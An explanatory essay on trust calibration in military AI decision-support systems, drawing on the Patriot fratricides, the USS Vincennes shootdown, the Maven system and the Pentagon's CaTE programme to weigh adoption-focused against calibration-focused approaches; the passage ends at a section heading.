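# Trust calibration in military AI: how developers and states try to make operators accept decision-support systems

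## What it means to trust a decision-support system to the right degree

A military decision-support system is software that offers a recommendation or an assessment, which a person may accept or reject. Armed forces already use such software to estimate the civilian harm a strike would cause and to calculate firing solutions for air defence (Mayer, 2023, *Trusting machine intelligence*). More ambitious designs would propose whole courses of action to a commander. The operator is the person who uses the output, who could be anyone from an analyst to a commander. Trust calibration is the attempt to match the operator's trust to how well the software performs, so that the operator follows good advice and catches bad advice.

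The US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system is a simple example. Its radar detects an object, and the software classifies it as, say, an incoming missile. An operator then checks that label against everything else the crew knows, including whose aircraft are in the area, what headquarters has reported and what the rules of engagement allow. The operator must authorise the shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode Patriot fires unless somebody stops it. This description comes from *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army engineering psychologist who had worked with air and missile defence systems for more than 35 years.

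### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, the operator's willingness to depend on a system when something is at stake. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's output. Trustworthiness is a property of the system in its intended use, and means how dependably it does what it should and avoids what it should not.

The distinction between attitude and behaviour owes most to *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people come to depend on machines. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, where the agent may be a person or a machine. It also borrows a chain from social psychology, in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances permit. Trust is the attitude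 in this chain, and many things can intervene between it and action.

An operator may trust a system and still not rely on it, because there is no time to switch it on or doing so takes more effort than it saves. An operator may also rely on a system without trusting it. Hawley recalls in *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, that he tested an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army had already spent the money and fielded the panel anyway, and soldiers used it because they had to.

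A system's trustworthiness can also change while people's trust in it stays the same. Patriot's engineers adapted the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system the United States built in the early 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard encountered there would have been a warhead. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in cluttered airspace shared with friendly aircraft, where software has many more chances to misidentify what it detects. This change in surroundings made much the same logic less trustworthy, even if people trusted it as much as before.

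Defence writing often conflates these ideas. In *Trusted Partners*, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) found that US military research had paid less attention to trust itself than to technical features meant to "build trust into the system". By the definitions above, engineers can build trustworthiness into a system but not trust, which depends on the operator.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

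An operator's trust in a system is calibrated when it matches what the system can actually do. Kraus and colleagues (2019), in *The More You Know*, credit this idea to the automation researcher Bonnie Muir, who described it in 1987. In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named the two ways calibration fails, calling it misuse when people rely on automation inappropriately and disuse when they reject what it can do.

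The cases behind this work came from factories, ships and cockpits. Lee and See cite pilots who trusted an autopilot and failed to take manual control as it flew their Airbus A320 into a crash. They also cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit of automation. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) describe the original problem as the practical one of helping operators of industrial and workplace systems decide when to rely on their tools.

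Lee and See describe three aspects of the match between an operator's trust and a system's capability. Calibration is how closely the two correspond overall. Trust that exceeds what the system's performance warrants is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is undertrust. Resolution is how finely trust varies with differences in capability. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the system or a particular moment.

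An example with invented figures shows the difference between calibration and resolution. Suppose an image-recognition tool identifies vehicles correctly 95 times in 100 in open desert by day, and 60 times in 100 in a town at dusk. An operator who expects those rates is well calibrated in both settings. Another operator expects 80 in the desert and 75 in the town. This operator has poor resolution, undertrusting the tool in the desert and overtrusting it in the town, where a mistake would probably kill more people. If the work divides equally between the two settings, the operator's average expectation is 77.5, the same as the tool's average performance, so a questionnaire that asked only about the tool in general would not reveal the problem.

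Trust can have functional and temporal specificity. A tool might be good at finding vehicles but bad at telling a military truck from a civilian one, and an operator with high functional specificity trusts it only for the first task. An operator with high temporal specificity trusts the tool less when dust blows in or an enemy starts jamming, and regains that trust when conditions improve.

Lee and See name three kinds of information that trust should rest on: performance (what the system has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Trust that rests on only one of them tends to be fragile. An operator who had seen Patriot's automatic mode hit missiles would have had evidence of its performance. But the operator could not have learned from any number of hits that the mode descended from a system for nuclear war, which would have been a reason for caution.

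People inclined to trust automation can still be good at noticing its failures. Lee and See report an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, against 18.7 per cent for the others. They call the result unexpected and suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular system they are using. This is only one experiment, but it gives some reason not to rely on selecting sceptical operators.

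Military writers have adopted the framework almost unchanged. Mayer writes of people "constantly evaluating and granting appropriate levels of trust" to machines, and Konaev and colleagues warn of disuse when trust is too low and overreliance when it is too high. They also point out that most of the underlying research was on conventional automation and expert systems. Software that learns from data can fail in ways that are harder to foresee, so the operator's task is the same but harder.

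### Four outcomes of a recommendation

When a system gives advice, the advice is right or wrong and the operator follows it or rejects it.

| | Operator follows the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct reliance | Good advice wasted; algorithm aversion if the operator rejects it because it comes from a machine |
| **Advice is wrong** | Automation bias | Error caught |

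*Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) describes automation bias as a tendency to favour information from automated systems over information from other sources. This bias produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on the machine's wrong advice, as when an operator fires at an airliner because the screen labels it a missile. An operator who overlooks a real missile because no alarm sounded commits an error of omission. Omission fits the table awkwardly, since the machine gave no advice and the operator took the lack of an alarm to mean there was no threat. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, another of Lee and See's cases, drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew did not intervene before it ran aground.

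The term "algorithm aversion" also requires care because it refers to a motive for rejecting advice. If an operator rejects a correct recommendation because a scout has just reported otherwise, the operator is weighing evidence, and may be doing so well. Experiments often count any rejection of correct advice as aversion, which makes aversion look more common than it is.

A single outcome also doesn't show whether trust was calibrated. Suppose a system is right 90 times in 100 and gives no hint of which ten recommendations are wrong. An operator who follows all 100 will make ten errors that fall in the automation-bias cell. One who rejects ten at random will, on average, reject nine good recommendations and one bad one. Rejection helps only if the operator has some information that the system lacks, or if one kind of mistake is far worse than the other. In air defence both kinds can be terrible,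 because a wrong shot can kill a friendly crew and a failure to fire can let a missile through.

The table also works only if someone can eventually establish whether the advice was right. Benk and Sokol regard this as the main limit of the approach. They argue that the approach suits well-defined problems, but that researchers have extended it to decisions whose goals and possible outcomes are unclear. Wreckage shows whether an object was an airliner, but when software recommends one plan of attack over another, nobody finds out what the rejected plan would have achieved.

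### Patriot, 2003: wrong advice that crews followed

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Hawley worked on studies which indicated that Patriot's automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft. The software was "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army therefore told units in its first guidance not to use that mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to direct each step of an engagement. The Army came out of the war very pleased with the system. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of future problems, but by his account it had no effect. Over the following years, the Army reduced Patriot crews' training and experience.

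A clear case of automation bias occurred on 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, when a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado and killed both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and so as a threat to the battery. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the British inquiry quoted in *Machine Failing*.

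Commanders responded by putting launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode but would not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, giving people a chance to check the target again. Within two weeks, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The battalion's tactical director ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it became ready. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot died.

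It is harder to say who followed what in this case, because nobody decided to accept a recommendation. The director either did not know the batteries' mode or forgot it under pressure, and under that arrangement an order to prepare became an order to shoot. An Army board found that the director had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight and recommended a reprimand, in effect for an error of omission. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight.

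Hawley thinks the Army had "trusted the system in a naïve manner" and trained its crews with rote drills rather than hard cases. Major General Michael Vane, then chief of air defence artillery, was similarly worried about "unwarranted trust in automation" when he asked for the study, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is fully automated, regardless of the doctrine on human control.

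Overtrust was only part of the explanation, because Patriot was also worse than it should have been. A Defense Science Board task force concluded in 2005 that its equipment for telling friend from foe had performed poorly, and that training exercises had already exposed the fault. *Machine Failing* traces this to a development process that let soldiers comment only when it was too late to change the design, and Hawley also blames that process. Better calibration would have helped with the crews' overtrust, but they would still have had only a minute to act.

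After Patriot shot down an F/A-18, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, withdrew the units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because getting permission could take longer than a missile's flight. He regards undertrust as a danger in its own right, since a large salvo of missiles will overwhelm operators who insist on supervising every shot.

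### USS *Vincennes*, 1988: correct data that officers did not use

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian small boats, fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines a powerful radar with computers able to track many aircraft at once. Accounts have differed ever since over what Aegis showed. Some of the confusion began with Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who first told the public that Aegis had tracked the aircraft descending towards the ship, as Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* recounts.

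The ship's data tapes contradict that. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed. Its data showed the airliner climbing steadily, reaching 13,500 feet when the missiles struck, and transmitting only the identification code the control tower had assigned to it.

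One of the crew's two false beliefs was that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter. An operator had picked up a brief signal of a type that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s, and had attributed it to the airliner. The operator had selected the airliner's symbol on the screen, but the area from which the equipment received replies did not move with the symbol. For almost 90 seconds, that area stayed near the joint military and civilian airfield the airliner had left, where a military aircraft on the ground could have produced the signal.

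The other false belief was that the aircraft was diving. Reports of falling altitude began only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire and came mainly from a petty officer whose own console would have displayed a climb. The officer who advised Captain Will Rogers on air threats passed the reports on without checking the readout in front of him, and later said he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Rogers was watching the boats, and the large screens he used could not display altitude.

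Fogarty's team concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. The officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the false reports of a dive had mattered. General George Crist of Central Command thought the last one "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was approaching the ship and not answering warnings, and time was running out. Rogers's superior had already agreed to an engagement about two minutes before the dive reports began, provided the ship warned the aircraft.

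It is still unclear why people thought the airliner was diving. Fogarty's team suggested that stress may have led them to bend the evidence to fit what they expected, or that they confused falling range with falling altitude. A later paper, *The Vincennes Incident*, explores a mix-up of track numbers, the labels the computers used to tell aircraft apart. In *Machine Failing*'s account of this theory, the airliner's track number changed from 4474 to 4131, and 4474 was reassigned to a US Navy aircraft far away. Anyone who asked for 4474 would then have received accurate data about the wrong aircraft. The Department of Defense investigators ruled out two aircraft sharing the number 4131, but this doesn't rule out the theory, which depends on the reuse of 4474. Their own timeline shows that an operator called up 4474 and got an aircraft 110 nautical miles away.

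The *Vincennes* case is therefore only partly the opposite of Patriot. The crew did not use correct information from Aegis, but nothing in the investigation suggests that anyone distrusted the system. The officers trusted their colleagues and did not look at the information themselves. Aegis had not recommended anything either, and Crowe noted that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify types of aircraft. The F-14 label was, if anything, a small case of overtrust in a signal that came from something else.

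The Aegis displays made it unnecessarily hard to see whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis in the 1970s, had pushed for an indicator that would show this, but lost the argument. Operators had to compare altitude readings taken at different times and calculate the change themselves, in combat. After the accident, Crowe recommended that the Navy consider adding "ascending" or "descending" to the large screen. That label would probably have helped Rogers more than any additional trust in Aegis.

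### What trust programmes are for

There are four competing views of what a military programme on trust should accomplish. On the adoption view, wary operators leave useful systems unused, so the programme should win their trust. On the calibration view, operators' trust should rise and fall with what the system can do in each situation, even if that means using it less. On the assurance view, evidence about the system must come before trust in it. That evidence can be set out in an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is trustworthy enough for a stated use. On the critical view, talk of trust mostly serves to get systems adopted, whatever the programme is called.

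## The case for winning operators' trust so that systems are used

Those who favor winning operators' trust argue that a decision-support system that works protects nobody if operators ignore it. They add that distrust is the usual reason operators ignore such systems, and that an adversary who does use them gains time.

In May 2026, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, said that an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports that the service turned to machine learning tools it already had because combat made it necessary. Conley was judging a tool in his own command, and nobody can know how many of the aircraft would have survived without it. But if he is even partly right, the command would have lost aircraft, and perhaps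 crews, had the tool gone unused.

It is harder to establish that operators neglect systems because they distrust them. They also neglect systems because they have no time to use them, and some systems are not worth using.

### From the Defense Science Board to RUSI

The Defense Science Board, which gives the US secretary of defense independent advice, made an early version of the argument in its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016). The study's scope ranged from uncrewed vehicles to software that only advises. The board called trust "core" to the defense department's success in adopting autonomy more widely. It expected that without trust, the department would adopt autonomous systems only in extreme cases, such as missions it could not perform any other way.

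The board used the planning of air operations to illustrate what the department stood to gain. Planning often took several days. Staff set objectives, chose targets, gathered intelligence on them and coordinated forces, and the information from each step was already going out of date when the next began. Software could revise the plan as new information arrived. Commanders saw the benefit but had serious concerns. The board urged the department to move faster because commercial companies were advancing the technology and adversaries could buy it too.

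The board listed good reasons for the commanders' hesitation. A machine may use different sensors from its human teammates and reason in a way they would not. It may fail to detect that conditions no longer match its designers' assumptions, or it may give people no sign of what it will do next and no way to stop it. The board also cited airline accidents of the 1990s in which the crew was trying to land while the flight computer was directing the plane to climb away for another attempt.

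Many of its remedies would therefore improve the machine as well as the operator's opinion of it. It recommended that systems show when they were outside their "envelope of competence". It suggested giving operators a system's training history, much as they can learn about a colleague from rank and service record. It also recommended that people and machines rehearse together, and that red teams, groups that think like an enemy, look for weaknesses at every stage of development.

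The board warned against overtrust as well as undertrust, so its study also supports the calibration view. But the study's main aim was to get systems used. Its first set of recommendations is about accelerating adoption, and the board valued well-calibrated trust largely because it thought adoption depended on it. The Federation of American Scientists objected in *Autonomous Military Technology at a “Tipping Point”* that the board had not considered catastrophic failures in any depth.

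Balis and O'Neill (2022) made a British version of this argument in *Trust in AI*, a paper for the London defence think tank RUSI. They argue that AI will not spread effectively through military decision-making unless operators, commanders, politicians and the public all trust it. Balis ran campaigns for training and mission rehearsal at QinetiQ, a defence technology company, and the paper builds on an earlier QinetiQ report about trust. The paper recommends more simulation and exercises, a field in which QinetiQ does business. This commercial interest is a reason to look for support elsewhere, though not to dismiss the argument.

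Balis and O'Neill divide trust into five "trust points":

- the purpose for which a force deploys the AI
- the data that goes in
- the process that turns data into an answer
- the answer that comes out
- the organisation around the system

They treat these as factors to multiply, so if trust in one is zero, the total is zero. A commander who trusts an algorithm but suspects the enemy has fed it false data will not use it. They consider the organisation the hardest of the five, because a headquarters that keeps its old layers of approval will gain little from faster software. They cite NASA, which made limited use of the autonomous functions on its early Mars rovers because it feared the consequences of failure. Large teams of engineers managed the rovers in detail instead. This is probably the paper's clearest example of distrust leading people to underuse a system.

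They argue that the matter is urgent because once one side uses AI to decide faster, the other comes under pressure to do the same. They report that a British armoured infantry brigade, testing automation on a deployment, cut parts of its planning process to a tenth of the usual time. Saving this time is an advantage only if the plans are about as good as before, and the paper gives no evidence on whether they were.

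### Plummer's three definitions of trustworthiness

Morgan Plummer is a former Army officer and defense official who now works for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. In *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted* (2025), he asks who gets to define "trustworthy" AI, whereas the board and RUSI had asked how to make people trust it. He sees three groups competing to define the term.

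| Who sets the definition | What "trustworthy" then means | What Plummer expects to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers and programme managers | Technical assurance, including resistance to poisoned data and other tampering | Elegant, secure but brittle systems, or heavy spending on systems that never fully enter service |
| Operators | Adoption: operators use the system and its use spreads | Spending on interfaces, field trials, data for tactical missions and performance in poor conditions |
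| Lawyers, political appointees and compliance officers | Explainability, a human in the loop and the ability to work with allies' systems | Somebody to blame when things go wrong, and little adoption |

Plummer accepts that a system could meet all three definitions, but he thinks that when they conflict, officials fall back on whatever is easiest to measure and defend in a programme review. He would put the operators' definition first and have the other two support it, because it is the operator who must decide under fire whether to use the tool or go back to a laminated checklist.

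The first of his three proposals is a "trust arbiter". The defense department's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer would take this role, report directly to the secretary and settle disputes between the technical, legal and operational definitions. The arbiter would also define measures of operator trust and could hold back a programme until operators had shown confidence in it.

Plummer's second proposal is for Congress to use the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets US defense policy, to require an operator trust assessment. The assessment would be a formal milestone for any AI system entering production or deployment. Officials would weigh it with other criteria such as cybersecurity and operational testing, and operators would give their views early and repeatedly. Plummer says AI programmes can now pass most major reviews without meaningful input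 from operators. Finally, he wants Congress to give military units money and freedom to try out and adapt AI systems in the field.

An assessment of this kind could stop a system's adoption as well as speed it up, so the proposal is more than a plan to persuade reluctant soldiers. Plummer's examples of wasted equipment include radios that passed every laboratory test and then overheated in the field, and logistics software that failed in an operational theatre. Soldiers were right to give up on those radios, and consulting them earlier might have helped where trying to win their trust would not.

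The argument's weak point is its definition of "trustworthy". If the word means that operators use a system, heavy use of a bad system counts as evidence that it is trustworthy. Soldiers used the early Patriot control panel, even though an insect could operate it, because the Army had given them nothing else.

### How the XVIII Airborne Corps came to use Maven

The best-documented attempt to win operators over was made by the XVIII Airborne Corps, a US Army formation that deploys at short notice to crises around the world. In 2020 its commander, Michael Kurilla, told his staff that he wanted the Army's first "AI-enabled Corps", according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. The corps developed the Maven Smart System for this purpose. Maven combines data from satellites and other sensors, and its algorithms highlight possible targets for analysts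 to review. It then sends strike requests through the chain of command for approval and on to a firing unit.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains how the corps did it. The research team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one of the development exercises. Under an agreement with the team, the corps shared data and gave it access to training. The paper is therefore well informed, but it is an account of a success by people the corps had invited in.

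Many soldiers did not want the system at first. One said, with an obscenity, that it didn't work. The corps and its contractors responded by working in cycles of about 90 days. In each cycle they set goals, built or changed the software, had soldiers try it in an exercise, and used the complaints to set the next goals. Sometimes they gave several companies the same task and compared the results. Kurilla judged progress more by how efficiently the corps could find and strike targets than by whether the developers had reached their planned milestones.

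Engineers from the companies sat beside soldiers during exercises and went with them on deployments. They taught soldiers to use the software and noted which features they found helpful or annoying. When soldiers noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm less accurate, they told the developers, who improved it for a wider range of weather. This probably builds more trust than a briefing, because the soldier who reported the fault can see that the developers fixed it.

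The exercises, called Scarlet Dragon, began with basic simulations and built up to units firing live rounds at practice targets. Soldiers could therefore learn how the system behaved before anything depended on it. U.S. defense department photographs show that Scarlet Dragon was still running in December 2025.

According to Probasco, experience overcame the early scepticism. Operators later began to switch algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling, which Probasco calls "justified skepticism". This is the best evidence in the paper for the adoption view, because it suggests that people who use a system heavily also learn when not to use it. But soldiers could see these failures happening, and the paper has no count of the times accuracy fell and nobody noticed.

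It is also unclear how much of the change was due to trust. Maven gave the Army's fire-support staff satellite images they could not otherwise get easily, so they might have used it despite considerable doubt about its algorithms. No similar unit received the software without the engineers and the exercises, so there is nothing to compare the corps with.

Probasco reports that the corps, with about 20 people, matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. Many regard the 2003 cell as the most efficient in US military history. The paper does not explain how performance was measured or give an error rate for either cell, so the comparison shows a large saving in staff but not whether the smaller cell chose targets as accurately.

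A second figure, 1,000 decisions an hour, is a goal Army leaders have set. It includes decisions to dismiss targets as well as to choose them, and works out to one every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people shared the work equally and nobody checked anyone else's, each would have 72 seconds per decision, slightly longer than the Patriot crew had before it shot down the Tornado in 2003.

Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps's deputy commander, has said that passing a target through the system now takes less than a minute, C4ISRNet reported. That is the time taken to move information, and a person may need much longer to judge whether the target is lawful. But Cogbill also gave Maven a grade of "C" in AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*.

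When Probasco wrote, the corps's version of Maven had no guaranteed long-term funding. In 2026, despite the "C", the defense department decided to make Maven a formal programme of record, which gives it an established place in the department's plans, according to CSET's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026).

### Familiarity, simulation and wider permissions

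Balis and O'Neill use the term "transitive trust" for cases where people trust a machine because they trust the person responsible for it. Their example is the French Army, whose parachute regiments lost confidence in their packs when machines were introduced to pack them. The army restored that confidence by insisting that the machine's supervisor jump with a pack chosen at random. Balis and O'Neill also describe how the British telecoms company BT brought in an AI tool to help replace the national telephone network. The project worked best when BT's longest-serving engineers, whom it might have expected to resist, worked directly with the AI specialists.

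The US Air Force has a particular need for such methods because it plans to fly crewed fighters alongside uncrewed aircraft that act as wingmen. Stassis (2026) reports in *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* that Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, said in July 2026 that simulations and exercises would be key to operators' trust in the uncrewed aircraft. Kendall had just compared machines with human operators and concluded, "Let the AI do it" (Stassis, *‘Let the AI do it’*, 2026). A simulator lets a pilot see far more of a wingman's behaviour than flying time allows, but it only approximates real combat, as Balis and O'Neill acknowledge.

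Another method is to widen a system's permissions gradually. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the service's command-and-control programmes, recommended starting with narrow uses, where operators would still have a good idea of what the answer should look like and could second-guess the machine. Cropsey, by then a lieutenant general, described the goal as "high trust human machine teams" in *AI Autonomy in the Fight*, the Air & Space Forces Association's record of one of its panels.

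At an Air Force conference in September 2026, Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the weapons company Epirus, imagined an officer with only seconds to act against a mass of drones. An officer who trusts a directed-energy weapon to stop them can save scarce interceptors for other threats. Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, reports that Hiatt wants people to begin "in the loop" and eventually sit outside it. Other speakers on the panel argued that the United States must prepare for fast and reckless enemy AI that may not operate under the same oversight. Hiatt's company sells weapons, but the shortage of time is real, as Patriot crews found with ballistic missiles.

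Cropsey and Hiatt both describe trust growing in stages, but it is difficult to get from Cropsey's position to Hiatt's. Cropsey's narrow uses are safe because people can check the answers. Each expansion gives the system tasks that are harder or slower to check, so operators have to rely on confidence they gained from earlier tasks, with little evidence of how the system performs on the new ones.

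Senior officials have sent airmen inconsistent messages about AI. *Trust Cannot Be Coded* (Smith, 2026), an article from an Air Force base published a month after the department's AI strategy memorandum, quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promising an "AI-first warfighting force". In May, Vice President JD Vance told graduates of the Air Force Academy not to "submit" to AI (Stassis, 2026, *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making*). Airmen's attitudes are also only part of the problem, because airmen cannot issue doctrine or permissions. Tucker (2026) writes in *Will airmen trust AI?* that making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions.

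### Rare errors

The main objection to the adoption view is that people's willingness to use a tool is weak evidence about its rare errors. Operators judge a tool largely by what they have seen it do, and most will not have seen the errors that matter most.

Suppose that a targeting tool makes a grave mistake once in 1,000 recommendations. An operator who works through 200 recommendations in exercises has an 82 per cent chance of seeing no such mistake, and may sincerely report full confidence. At the corps's target of 1,000 decisions an hour, the tool would make the mistake about once an hour if each decision relied on one recommendation. The French parachute test is also unlikely to reveal a rare fault. Choosing the pack at random gave the supervisor a strong reason to make sure that every pack was good, but if one in 1,000 was faulty, the supervisor would land safely 999 times in 1,000.

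Plummer argues that the department can measure operator trust with practical questions instead of depending on "vibes". Does the system work when the enemy disrupts communications or when bandwidth is low? Does it reduce the operator's mental load? Can command post staff connect it to their other systems without an engineering degree? When it fails, as it eventually will, does it fail gracefully or catastrophically? In Plummer's view, a system that gives wrong answers is not trustworthy, however many approvals it has.

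This partly answers the objection, because testers who deliberately jam a link or degrade an image can provoke failures that might take months to appear in ordinary use. Asking whether a system fails gracefully also shifts attention from how often it fails to how much harm each failure does. A tool fails gracefully if it warns the operator that an image is too poor to classify, whereas Patriot's software failed catastrophically when it labelled the Tornado as a missile.

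However, testers can only create the bad conditions they think of. Also, Plummer's questions about communications and failure concern trustworthiness, and those about mental load and connections concern ease of use. None measures trust, meaning an operator's willingness to depend on the system, and a test team could answer most of them without learning whether operators have it. Plummer has in effect replaced operators' confidence with evidence about the system, which is close to what he wanted from the engineers in a supporting role. Operators would still be important in choosing the test conditions, since they know what a failing network looks like in the field, and in deciding which failures they could accept.

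Even a sound assessment of a system would soon go out of date. Balis and O'Neill warn against "trust and forget" and suggest that armed forces check AI systems for "continuing trustworthiness", just as they check that aircraft remain fit to fly. For software that changes every 90 days, as Maven did, that could mean a new assessment about four times a year.

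## The case for matching trust to what a system can do

The calibration view, that trust should match what a system can do, comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. By this standard, a programme that lowers operators' trust in a weak system has succeeded. A programme can match operators' expectations to a system by teaching them to expect more, less, or different things in different conditions. It can also improve the system until it deserves the trust they already have.

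Supporters of adoption and supporters of calibration both want operators to use systems that work well, but they disagree about mediocre ones. Suppose experienced analysts find vehicles in towns more accurately than the software does, and so stop using it there. This is a problem for anyone who measures success by adoption, but not for anyone who measures it by calibration. Soldiers of the XVIII Airborne Corps were using Maven well when they switched off its algorithms because accuracy had fallen, even though this lowered any count of use.

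The argument for calibration is that both too little trust and too much cause harm. Saliba (2025), in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence Challenge for Systems Engineering*, listed reduced mission effectiveness as the consequence of under-using AI in armaments, and misplaced confidence and inadequate oversight as the consequences of relying on it too much. Research that CSET cites suggests that people tend to overtrust a machine's recommendations under high stress. If so, operators in combat are already prone to overtrust, and a programme that only raised trust would make this worse. CSET also notes that software which learns may change its behaviour in ways that make people trust it less, so nobody can assume in advance whether a programme should raise or lower trust.

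### The Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation

The main American attempt to put this view into practice is the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE). The US defense department's research and engineering office founded it in 2023 with the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. AI products were multiplying without established standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust in them, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*. The founders wanted methods for showing that a system was safe and reliable before the department fielded it.

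They were also short of time. GovCIO Media's *DOD is Standing Up a Pilot Center to Help Assess AI Trustworthiness* reported that the department was starting to speed up its military use of AI. And they had little earlier work to build on. CSET had found the word "trust" in the descriptions of only 18 of the military's 789 research components on autonomy, and 11 of 287 on AI.

CaTE defines calibrated trust as a process in which people work towards an ideal state of placing "an appropriate amount of trust in machine intelligence based on its strengths and weaknesses" (quoted in the research log *CaTE Guidebook provides recommendations on discussing, designing, and integrating trust*, 2026). The definition allows trust to fall as well as rise, but does not specify how much trust is appropriate for a given level of performance.

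In April 2025 Andrew Mellinger, Tyler Brooks, Christopher Fairfax and Daniel Justice published CaTE's guidebook on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by a person. It covers weapons that use machine learning. Its recommendations are for both developers and testers, and concern the weapon's trustworthiness as well as the operator's trust (*CaTE guidebook publication details and scope*, 2026). Developers who follow this approach have to design for the operator from the start, and testers have to examine the operator along with the weapon. Companion guides cover designing human-machine teams and planning tests of how people and AI work together.

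The office that co-founded CaTE gave testers more specific instructions in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). Several of the guidebook's checks, which come from the department's chief digital and AI office, are directly relevant to calibration.

| Subject of the check | What testers should do |
|---|---|
| Mental models | Find out how operators think the system works, and whether that lets them predict its behaviour |
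| Boundary awareness | Evaluate what operators know about the system's limits |
| Explanations | Measure how the system's explanations affect decisions and mission performance |
| Trust and reliance | Measure trust across operating conditions and compare it with the system's performance |
| Training quality | Assess training on representative soldiers, not on engineers, contractors or hand-picked crews |

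The last check is needed because engineers who helped build a system may know from experience when to doubt it, so testing the training on them would make it look more effective than it is.

These checks still need good measures. In September 2025, two years after CaTE's founding, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* described the department's models and measures of human-autonomy teaming as "not yet comprehensive or mature".

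It is unclear whether CaTE is still active in late 2026. The latest work under its name appears to be *CaTE Data Curation for Trustworthy AI* (Clemens-Sewall, Cervantes and colleagues, August 2025), which advises developers on preparing data. It is about making systems trustworthy and concerns operators only indirectly. *Secure, Robust and Scalable AI/Autonomy* (Sablon, 2025), a set of slides by the defense official responsible for trusted AI, included CaTE among efforts that the official's office would support and expand "as funding allows".

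### Trials with more than 80 soldiers

CaTE gave part of its work to the Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory at the Army's Armaments Center, which had to develop standards for measuring calibrated trust in AI-enabled armaments. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, by Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, describes how the laboratory gathered data from more than 80 soldiers at tabletop exercises, simulations, force-on-force exercises (in which units fight each other) and events where engineers were integrating the equipment. The researchers also wrote a survey specifically about trust in AI weapons.

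The researchers accompanied soldiers on live exercises and recorded the problems the soldiers had with the real systems. They used the recordings to build a virtual experiment with the same terrain, controllers and systems. A live exercise can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for, but it never happens the same way twice. In the virtual version, researchers could make a robot lose its target behind the same ridge for every soldier, then change one feature of the display and see whether soldiers noticed the loss sooner.

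The method is promising, but more than 80 soldiers is a small number to divide among so many settings. If each soldier took part in only one of the four kinds of event, and the groups were equal, each group would have had about 20 soldiers. That might be enough to find a confusing control, but not to learn how soldiers respond to rare failures. It is also difficult to design surveys that measure something that matters for behaviour. And a high trust score doesn't show whether trust is well calibrated unless it is compared with the weapon's performance in the same conditions.

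### From weapons to advice

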